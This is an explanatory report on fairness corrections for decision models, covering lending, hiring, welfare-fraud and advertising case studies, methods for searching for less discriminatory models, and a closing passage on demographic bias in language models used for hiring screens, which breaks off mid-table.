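The guarantees depend on conditions that a firm may not meet, so researchers also test the techniques in experiments. Chen and colleagues compared eight techniques, including reweighing, adversarial debiasing and the equalized-odds correction. They used five public datasets covering US incomes, reoffending, German credit, a bank's deposit customers and healthcare needs, and combined these with different protected attributes and four kinds of model to make 44 tasks. They ran each technique 20 times on each task, training each time on a random 70% of the records and testing on the rest.

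### Who gains and who loses

In 32 of the tasks, the models had to be fair on a single attribute, such as sex. Applying eight techniques to each task gave 256 combinations. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of these and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. True positive rates changed in much the same way. The table gives average selection rates across the 32 tasks.

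| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.9% | 34.8% | 14.1 |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 6.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 10.8 |
| Equalized-odds correction | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 |

Reweighing changed the two groups' selection rates by similar amounts, while adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap mainly by selecting fewer people from the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues describe the overall pattern as zero-sum. They count every extra favourable decision as a benefit, even a mistaken one, such as a loan to someone who will default. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 61% of the combinations.

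They also tried correcting decisions only for the disadvantaged group, keeping the uncorrected model's decisions for the advantaged group. They used MirrorFair, which trains one model on the original records and another on a counterfactual version of them, then combines the predictions. Compared with using MirrorFair on everyone, correcting one group raised the advantaged group's selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The disadvantaged group did equally well in 31 tasks, and accuracy was about the same in 28. But the gap in selection rates was wider in half of the tasks, and the overall selection rate rose by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3. A lender may be able to make the extra loans, but an employer with a fixed number of interviews can give one group more places only by giving another group fewer.

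Mitigation can also leave everyone worse off. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Zietlow and colleagues on images, and by Maheshwari and colleagues on images and text, in which techniques narrowed gaps by making results worse for the advantaged group without helping the disadvantaged one, an effect known as levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that large image models fit their training examples almost perfectly, so they satisfy a fairness constraint on those examples but do poorly on new images. The models for tables of records still made errors on 9% of their training data, and the corrections affected each group similarly in training and testing.

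Correcting for one attribute can increase bias on another, as Chen and others found in an earlier study. In the new experiments, 12 tasks covered two attributes, which divided people into four groups, such as white men and non-white women. The least favoured group's selection rate rose in 68% of the combinations of technique and task. The selection rate of the second most favoured group, which is usually disadvantaged on one of the two attributes, fell about as often as it rose. A correction can therefore help non-white women at the expense of white women or non-white men.

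### Simple cutoffs against elaborate methods

Setting a separate cutoff for each group is one of the simplest corrections, and it can preserve accuracy as well as or better than more elaborate methods, contrary to what researchers have often assumed. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this on five sets of US census records, each covering 0.6 to 2.3 million people. They trained 1,000 models on each set to predict outcomes such as income or employment. Some were ordinary models, and others used techniques that act before or during training, including the reductions method. Cruz and Hardt then took the model with the most accurate underlying scores, whatever its fairness, and gave each racial group its own cutoff. For any size of equalized-odds gap, the result was at least as accurate as any of the 1,000 models with that gap.

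They attribute earlier findings against group cutoffs to unequal comparisons. Researchers usually set the cutoffs to remove the gap completely but let the competing method leave a small gap, which reduces accuracy less. The researchers also compared methods that used different underlying models, so a method could win because its model predicted better.

Cruz and Hardt put models on an equal footing with a step they call unprocessing, which keeps the scores of a model trained for fairness but chooses new group cutoffs purely for accuracy. Suppose a model trained for fairness is right 79% of the time with a gap of 5 points between groups, and an ordinary model is right 81% of the time with a gap of 20 points, so neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises the first model's accuracy only to 80%, the ordinary model has the better scores. The ordinary model should then be at least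 as accurate as the first when its cutoffs are set to allow the same 5-point gap.

The finding fits Hardt and colleagues' theorem that correcting a good score adds little loss. Woodworth and colleagues proved that correction after training does badly in special cases, but those cases did not appear in the census data. However, Cruz and Hardt had far more records than most firms do. They also chose the cutoffs using records kept out of training, which avoids the failure seen in the data on mathematics students.

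Firms that cannot set a separate cutoff for each group can use methods that act before or during training. Of these, the reductions method and FairGBM, a version of boosted decision trees with fairness constraints, gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. Training with the reductions method took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model. Fair representations could achieve small gaps between groups but lost a lot of accuracy.

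### From benchmarks to real records

Public datasets are an imperfect guide to company records. The German credit data cover only 1,000 people, so a 30% test set has 300. The income data that Chen and colleagues used come from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, which is not a decision any company makes. Cruz and Hardt used far more census records, from 2018, but their tasks are similarly artificial. Both studies also split each dataset at random into training and test records, so the people in the two sets were similar. A firm cannot count on the people it uses a model on being similar to those in its training data.

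Souligne and colleagues ran a harder test using the health records of 11,160 US patients with an irregular heartbeat. They trained models to predict strokes using patients from six states in 2018 and 2019, then tested them on patients from five other states in 2020 and 2021. Black patients made up 9% of the training group and 28% of the test group. The share of patients who had a stroke within two years was 7% in the training group and 15% in the test group.

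Using a single technique narrowed the equalized-odds gap between groups defined by race and sex in only 22% of trials, and on average the gap grew by 7 percentage points. Combining techniques narrowed the gap in 26% of trials, but on average it grew by 16 points. In the researchers' earlier tests of the same techniques on artificial datasets, each designed to contain the kind of bias that a technique addresses, the gap shrank on average.

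The correction was fitted to patients from a different place and time, which may explain much of the failure. Small numbers probably contributed too. The test set included 679 Black patients. At the overall stroke rate, about 100 of them would have had a stroke, or roughly 50 of each sex. A true positive rate of 30% among 50 people has a margin of error of about 13 points.

In one successful trial with a random forest, reweighing followed by training on samples balanced between groups cut the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4, while the area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.824 to 0.813. However, the researchers picked successes like this one from many trials on the same test patients, so some may be due to chance. A firm that chose a method this way would need to confirm the result on records it had not used to make the choice.

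Separate cutoffs for each group have given more encouraging results on credit data. *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* (Ying, 2026) describes a study by Ying and Haokun Du of 1.53 million loan applications. They grouped applicants by how complete their financial histories were. All four kinds of model they tested were less accurate for people with sparse histories, by up to 20% on some measures. Giving each group its own approval cutoff could remove almost all of this difference. A compromise that maintained or improved performance in every group removed about half.

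The method is easier to use because it groups applicants by how complete their files are, which a lender already knows, rather than by race or sex. It would narrow a racial gap only to the extent that errors on sparse files caused the gap. Blattner and Nelson found that minority applicants' credit files contain less information, which suggests that the method could help, but Ying and Du's comparison does not test this.

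### How a working system can undo a correction

A correction can also fail because of a firm's later decisions, since equalizing selection rates at one cutoff does not ensure that they are equal at any other. Suppose a company adjusts its hiring model so that 30% of men and 30% of women score above 0.7, the cutoff for an interview. Later it has fewer vacancies and raises the cutoff to 0.9. If 10% of men and 2% of women score above 0.9, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's falls from 1 to 0.2, although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

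People who review the model's recommendations can reintroduce a gap too. If recruiters turn down 10% of the men and 30% of the women whom the corrected model recommends, the final selection rates are 27% and 21%, a ratio of 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. Reviewers can also correct a model's mistakes, but doctors at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied corrected little of the bias. Participants in an exercise described by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, examined two real systems that relied on human reviewers to catch unfairness. They concluded that both seemed to have reinforced the reviewers' own biases.

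Many firms use several models in sequence, and the combined result can be biased even if each model looks fair when tested separately. Suppose applicants must pass both a model that scores résumés and one that scores recorded interviews. Tested on all 100 men and 100 women who applied, each model passes 50 people of each sex. But 40 men and only 10 women pass both, because the women who do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, cite a proof by Dwork and Ilvento that fair components do not guarantee a fair system.

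Small gaps can also compound across stages. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but women's overall selection rate is 73% of men's.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's city government tested a welfare fraud model for bias, corrected it and then ran a trial on real applicants. The city faced the same problem as a company that trains a model on its employees' past decisions. It disclosed its code and documents to journalists, who published their findings in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project.

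Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it did. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers' first look at each application. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 variables such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

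The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group. Because this share is calculated out of everyone in the group, the city could measure it by reviewing only the flagged applications. In a first test on applications from 2021 and 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens.

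The city then reweighted the training records. Among past applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the rest. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

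Even at this stage, reweighting had side effects. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. The original model's flags had also been wrong more often for Dutch applicants (40%) than for others (33%), and reweighting widened that difference too.

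Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model led to more investigations than before, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to identify a real problem.

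Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cutoff that was too low. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on cases with such a high rate of problems gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Raising the cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

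Chance may account for part of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the z-score would be 1.4, which is not statistically significant. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the z-score would be 2.1, and the difference would be significant. Privacy law also prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to rely on totals that the city calculated. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

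In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. According to the Pulitzer Center, the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, though its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch citizens.

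### Meta's advertising correction

Meta has used a correction on a much larger scale, under a legal settlement. According to the US Justice Department's case summary for *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the department alleged in 2022 that the algorithms that chose who saw housing ads on Facebook relied partly on protected attributes. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the resulting disparities and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

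Meta has described the system in a white paper and an academic paper. It compares the groups that see an advertisement with the groups that could have seen it, and calls the difference the variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

A group's delivered share is its share of the times Meta showed the advertisement. Its eligible share is based on how often people in the advertiser's target audience saw any advertisement on Meta in the previous 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men's delivered share is 40%, the variance is 10 percentage points. Meta uses people's stated sex and BISG estimates of their race.

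Each time someone opens Facebook, advertisers compete for that person's attention in an automatic auction. When an advertisement is reaching too few people in one group, Meta's system raises its bids for users who would correct the imbalance, or lowers its bids for others. The advertiser does not see these changes. Of the housing advertisements that Meta shows at least 1,000 times, 81% must have a variance of at most 10 points for race, and 91.7% must meet the same limit for sex.

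The consultancy Guidehouse checks compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies and has no access to the underlying data, so it can do little to check whether those totals are right.

Imana and colleagues ran their own test by buying 36 pairs of advertisements, each with the same content and a budget of $20. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the correction on. The advertisements were really for other things, such as golf and a hair product, because Meta forbids unlabelled housing advertisements. Without the correction, the variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 pairs used to study race. With it, the variance was below 10 points in all 18 and below 5 in 15.

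The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected ads. This guarantees that those ads will look fairly close to the target. But very different ads reached similar audiences after the correction, which is good evidence that it changed who saw them.

On average, the correction also reduced each advertisement's reach by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a given number of people by 12%. For the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons, so some of the added equality came from reducing both groups' exposure. The researchers also tested an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, at a lower cost, so these losses were not an unavoidable result of reducing disparities.

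The settlement's targets have other gaps. They measure how often Meta shows an advertisement, not how many people see it, so showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also let 19% of advertisements exceed the 10-point limit for race, no matter how often those advertisements are shown. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the 19% shown most often accounted for 79% of all showings. If showings of housing advertisements are similarly concentrated, Meta could meet the target while leaving most showings uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues did not find that it did so.

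Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit advertisements, but it worked much less well there. Black users accounted for 60% to 65% of showings of the uncorrected hair-product advertisement. Labelling it as housing reduced this to about 44%, but labelling it as a job or credit advertisement reduced it only to between 55% and 60%. Meta has no legal targets for those two categories. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight of Meta's housing obligations would run through 27 June 2026.

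### Does fairness cost accuracy?

When the labels are correct and the firm already makes the best use of its scores, a binding fairness constraint lowers accuracy because it rules out the most accurate decisions. In the loan example, the original model classifies 86% of the 2,000 applicants correctly. The randomised correction for equalized odds lowers this to 80%, because the lender makes more mistakes in group B and no fewer in group A.

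Yet accuracy sometimes rises in experiments. In Souligne and colleagues' stroke data, one combination of techniques raised a decision tree's AUC from 0.653 to 0.757 while narrowing its gap. The original tree was a poor model, and the combination replaced it with an average of many trees, which usually predicts better with or without a fairness aim. Cruz and Hardt likewise found that some models trained for fairness were more accurate than ordinary ones on new records. They suggest this may be partly because these methods use much more computing time. A firm might therefore have obtained such gains by improving the first model without any fairness constraint.

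Biased labels can make a more accurate model appear less accurate. In the promotion example, the model that found every good performer would seem ten percentage points less accurate than the biased one, only because the managers had overlooked 200 people.

Profit can also rise when some measures of accuracy fall. In Ying and Du's credit data, the cutoffs that did most to equalize performance between groups lowered some measures of predictive performance but produced the highest estimated profit, because they approved good borrowers whom the single cutoff had rejected. If a given score had corresponded to the same chance of repayment in both groups, and the loans were otherwise alike, a single cutoff would have been the most profitable. The gain therefore suggests that the models' scores were inaccurate for people with sparse files. A lender without repayment data for the applicants it refused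 would need to make trial loans to confirm such profits.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* found a clearer trade-off when it compared borrowers from lower-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. More advanced models predicted default better for both groups but did little to close the gap in access to credit. Lower approval cutoffs for the poorer neighbourhoods gave creditworthy borrowers there equal access, but more people defaulted, which harmed them and reduced the lender's profit. Combining a better model with separate cutoffs improved both fairness and profit relative to current practice, but the lender would have earned more by adopting the better model without the fairness goal.

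## Can a firm find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity?

A firm can train many ordinary models, discard those that are not accurate enough and keep the one with the smallest disparity, instead of training a model under a fairness constraint. This can work because a set of records rarely determines a single best model. Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity.

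Some of the variation between models is random. A training program may start from random values or go through the records in a random order, and firms usually split the records into training and test sets at random. The rest comes from the developer's decisions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) lists these as the choice of dataset, variables, type of model and settings. A model that relies more on income and one that relies more on credit history may predict default equally well but approve different people.

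In an invented example, a lender trains five models and tests them on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 600 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 400 would.

| Model | Good borrowers refused (A, B) | Defaulters approved (A, B) | Accuracy | Approval rate (A, B) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 110 | 100, 50 | 84% | 64%, 34% | 30 |
| 2 | 80, 80 | 80, 80 | 84% | 60%, 40% | 20 |
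| 3 | 100, 60 | 60, 100 | 84% | 56%, 44% | 12 |
| 4 | 70, 90 | 90, 70 | 84% | 62%, 38% | 24 |
| 5 | 130, 50 | 50, 150 | 81% | 52%, 50% | 2 |

A lender that looked only at accuracy might choose Model 1. If it required 84% accuracy and then chose the smallest gap, it would choose Model 3. Model 5 has almost no gap but makes 60 more mistakes.

Two equally accurate models can affect borrowers and the lender differently. Compared with Model 1, Model 3 refuses 40 more good borrowers in group A and approves 50 more defaulters in group B. It also approves 10 more defaulters overall. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the lender earns the equivalent of 380 repaid loans with Model 1 and 360 with Model 3. The lender therefore has to decide what "equally accurate" means before it searches for an alternative model.

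### Should firms have to search?

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. Developers are unlikely to find it by accident, because each choice they make rules out many other models, and a developer who measures only accuracy has no reason to revisit those choices. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from equally good ones may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of them.

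Black and colleagues conclude that the law should require firms to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using one in employment, housing or credit. They place this duty on firms because firms already train and compare many candidate models, while a rejected applicant usually lacks the data, money and computing power to do so. In a shorter paper, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), they add that it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" if the firm could have found an equally accurate, less discriminatory one with reasonable effort.

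Sceptics reply that such a search has no clear stopping point, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a financial-services blog by Pace, who complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Sceptics also doubt that the search can reduce disparities by a meaningful amount. A firm that tries hundreds of models may also find one that looks fairer only by luck.

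### What the theory says

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when differences in base rates force a firm to choose between accuracy and equal selection rates. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight the firm gives to false positives. Some set of decisions with no gap is at least as useful as the firm's model whenever the model's usefulness is no higher than:

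U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, p₁ and p₂ are their base rates, with p₁ the higher, n₊ is the number of people who would repay, and n₋ is the number who would default.

With λ set to 1, U* in the loan example is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. Counting the mistakes gives the same answer. Perfect decisions would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. To equalize the groups, the lender would have to make 200 mistakes, or 10% of the 2,000 decisions, by refusing good borrowers in group A or approving defaulters in group B. A model that is 84% accurate already makes 320 mistakes, so different base rates do not prevent the lender from closing the gap at the same accuracy. At 95% accuracy, with only 100 mistakes, the gap would be at least 10 points.

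Laufer and colleagues conclude that alternatives with a smaller disparity exist in most reasonable settings. But their calculation assumes that whoever makes the lending decisions knows who will repay. It shows that a gap is not mathematically unavoidable, but not that a model could close it using the variables the lender has.

Finding the best alternative is also hard. Even a firm that knew the true chance of repayment for every type of applicant would have to choose which types to approve, and each choice would change both usefulness and the gap. With 30 types, there are more than a billion combinations. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any combination beats the current model is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their proof shows that the task is at least as hard as the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the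 numbers in a list add up to a given total.

However, the same firm could efficiently find a combination very close to the best. The difficulty of finding the best one is therefore a weak excuse if the law requires only that a firm not miss a substantial improvement. This result also assumes full knowledge of the applicants, so it does not guarantee that a firm can train a nearly ideal model from limited records.

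### Why the chosen model looks better than it is

A model can have the smallest gap in a test because it is fairer or because of chance in who was tested. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 20 points, with approval rates of 60% and 40%, and the lender tests each one on 200 people per group. Chance typically moves a measured gap by about 5 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would be about 8 points instead of 20. Testing every model on the same people makes the errors partly shared, so the smallest measured gap usually understates the true gap by less. Measuring the chosen model again on records not used in the search gives an estimate that isn't skewed by the selection.

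To test a search for models with smaller gaps, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models with each method. They repeatedly drew 100 of these, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and measured its performance on another. On US census data about income, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 points smaller than the average tree's. For random forests trained on resampled data, the gap was one point smaller and usefulness rose slightly. For logistic regression, the gap was 1.7 points smaller, but usefulness fell somewhat.

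On the much smaller German credit dataset, the search did not significantly reduce the disparity. On new records, the chosen model had the smallest disparity of the 100 about 1% of the time, roughly as often as a random pick would. Even with random forests on the larger census data, it did so at most 37% of the time. A firm that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that.

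A plaintiff could exploit the same kind of luck by waiting for data on actual applicants and then picking whichever model happens to look better. At the extreme, a rule could approve only the people in the old records who repaid, plus everyone who applied later. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and show no gap on the new, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by how it can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants, which requires judgement as well as measurement.

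### When to stop

Hays and colleagues answer the complaint about endless searching with a stopping rule. The firm sets a threshold, γ, equal to the cost of training a model divided by the value it places on reducing the disparity by one point. It stops once it can show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the expected reduction from training one more model is below γ.

The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The firm knows neither number, so the rule uses an upper limit for each. A model with a gap of u can improve by at most u, because the gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, where t is at least 2, the upper limit on the chance of beating the best one is:

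p̄ₜ = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, such as 5%. The firm stops when u × p̄ₜ is less than γ. The table uses Model 3's gap of 12 points as the best so far.

| Models trained | Average chance that the next one is better | Upper limit on that chance | Upper limit on expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 44% | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 1% | 7.4% | 0.9 points |
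| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.12 points |

The upper limit is much higher than the average because it allows for an unlucky start and has to hold however long the firm continues. The firm can therefore check the result after every model and stop at any point. If a model costs $1,000 to train and test, and the firm values each point of reduction at $2,000, γ is half a point. If the best gap is still 12 points, the firm would stop after 196 models.

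The guarantee holds only if the firm fixes a randomised training procedure in advance and uses it to train each model independently, without using earlier results to guide later attempts. Each model must also meet the firm's business needs, for example by passing an accuracy threshold.

Because the firm can only measure gaps on a limited number of people, the best model's measured gap may be smaller than its true gap by chance. The rule also assumes that this difference does not shrink, on average, as the search finds models with smaller measured gaps. If it did, the true gap could fall faster than the measured one, and the firm might stop searching too early. The inequality printed in the paper is reversed, but the description in words matches what the proof needs.

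Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data, using three common types of model. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percent in every case, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. A firm cannot observe the true gain and has to rely on the rule's upper limit, which would still be about 1.4 points after 60 models if the best gap were 12 points. A firm would therefore usually have to train more models to get the certificate than to get most of the benefit.

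The gap between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 points between the most and least equal models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. But these are the extremes among a very large number of models. For boosted decision trees on the mortgage data, the gap averaged 19.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Each dataset had 3,000 records, while lenders may have millions, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less.

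The guarantee did not always hold in these tests. With δ at 5%, it should have failed in no more than 5% of searches. It never failed for ordinary models on the mortgage data, but it failed in 38% of searches for random forests on the employment data. Failures almost disappeared when the researchers supplied the true gaps instead of measured ones, so the assumption about measurement caused the problem. They attribute this to their artificial test setup and expect the assumption to hold in practice, but have not shown that it does.

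### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one training procedure, so a firm cannot use it to judge what it could achieve with different variables, another type of model or better labels. In the promotion example, managers overlooked good performers who worked at night, and retraining on the same records a thousand times would not identify them. The rule also limits only the reduction in disparity per model, so a thousand more models could still reduce it considerably together, even if each was not worth its cost.

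Deliberately changing how a model is trained can reduce the gap more than retraining it repeatedly. Hays and colleagues also trained mortgage models with Fairlearn, free software that limits the gap during training. For logistic regression, the average gap fell from 30.0 to 24.1 points, while accuracy fell from 73.4% to 73.3%. A firm whose certificate shows little left to gain from retraining could try changes like this instead.

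### The Upstart case

Upstart is an online lending platform whose model uses information about borrowers' education as well as their credit. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. The three agreed to appoint Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes such a search. The monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the threshold below which it looked for alternatives. It then used an optimisation program to try many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and different model settings. It would not recommend a model that created a substantial new disparity for another group.

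Most candidate models were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap. The monitor focused on two, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart's measure of error combines mistakes about default and early repayment, and the public report does not give the measure's scale.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
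| Change in investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants relative to white applicants, and Model 4 raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts repayment correctly, which the monitor knew was untrue, and nobody could check how rejected applicants would have repaid.

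The monitor judged Model 2 accurate enough and Model 4 too inaccurate. It had calculated that the average error of Upstart's model was uncertain by about 10 points either way, and accepted any alternative whose error fell within that range. By the time the monitor finished, Upstart had replaced the model, so the monitor recommended using the same method for future versions.

Upstart objected to this way of comparing accuracy. The company tests two models on the same parts of the data and compares their errors on each part. Suppose Upstart's model has errors of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 on five parts, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every part. The alternative's average error of 125 is within the range of about 113 to 127 for Upstart's model, so the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart's test would show that the alternative is consistently worse.

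Upstart's test is better at showing that a difference exists, but the monitor argued that a real difference may be too small to matter. In a separate experiment, an alternative's error was 8.9 points worse than a baseline's on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This result gives the monitor's argument limited support, because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables. The monitor's range is also an imperfect measure of what matters to a business. It shrinks to about 5 points when calculated from 15 parts of the data instead of five, but a given increase in error would cost investors the same amount either way.

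Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, never resolved the dispute. The monitor's final report, published under the same title in 2024, warned that a firm that insists on exactly equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model. In the monitor's experience, alternatives usually score somewhat worse because developers have already tuned the existing model to the chosen measure. Upstart replied that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that the monitor's standard would reduce accuracy unacceptably.

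Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing but, citing operating costs, planned to use it to reduce disparate impact only when the ratio falls below 0.80. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

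## What changes when the model is a language model?

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. A company can give one a résumé and a job advertisement and ask whether to interview the applicant. Unlike the models described so far, which must first be trained on a company's records, a language model can make this decision without any. If the company does supply records, the model combines them with what it learned elsewhere. Its bias can therefore come from the company's records, from its general training or from later tuning by its developer.

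### How company records reach the model

To fine-tune a language model, a company continues training it on past cases, each written out as text with the recorded decision as the answer. As with logistic regression, the training adjusts the model's weights to match the recorded answers, so a model fine-tuned on recruiters' decisions learns to copy them, including the recruiters' prejudices. Label bias and selective labels cause the same problems as in a model trained on a table.

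A company can instead put examples in the prompt, the text it gives the model with each request. The prompt might describe 16 past applicants, give the decision on each, and then ask about a new one. The model's weights stay the same, and the examples affect only that answer. With so few examples, it matters a lot which ones the company chooses. At the consulting firm in *Hiring as Exploration*, under 5% of the people hired were Black or Hispanic, so a random sample of 16 hires would include no Black or Hispanic people at least 44% of the time.

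Retrieval searches company documents for text related to the request, such as job requirements, a description of the company's culture or notes on earlier candidates, and adds it to the prompt. Those notes can carry an interviewer's prejudice into the prompt even if the company never trains a model on them. The search can also be biased if it chooses which résumés to consider. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) recounts Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 finding that résumé searches often ranked White-associated names above Black-associated ones.

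### What the model learned elsewhere

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which contains people's stereotypes. They then tune it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, a stage called post-training. Researchers can separate the effects of the two stages by giving a model the same hiring task before and after post-training.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that demographic effects were weak before post-training. Afterwards, the models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. The paper concludes that post-training caused the change. Part of the change may reflect noisier answers before post-training, when models follow instructions less reliably.

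In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) found that post-training made the ten models they tested 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, with eight of the ten shifting in that direction. Post-training also made different models' decisions much more alike, probably because the models came to judge skills and college subjects similarly. If one employer's model rejects an applicant, other employers' models are then more likely to reject that applicant too.

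### An audit of 14 models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a matched-pair audit of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, making 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one profile and distinctively White in the other. Each model assessed one profile at a time, along with the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

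GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Across all pairs, it accepted White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often, about the same gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. No later model significantly favoured White-sounding names.

| Result | Models, with the gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
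| Favoured White-sounding names | GPT-3.5-turbo (2.12) |
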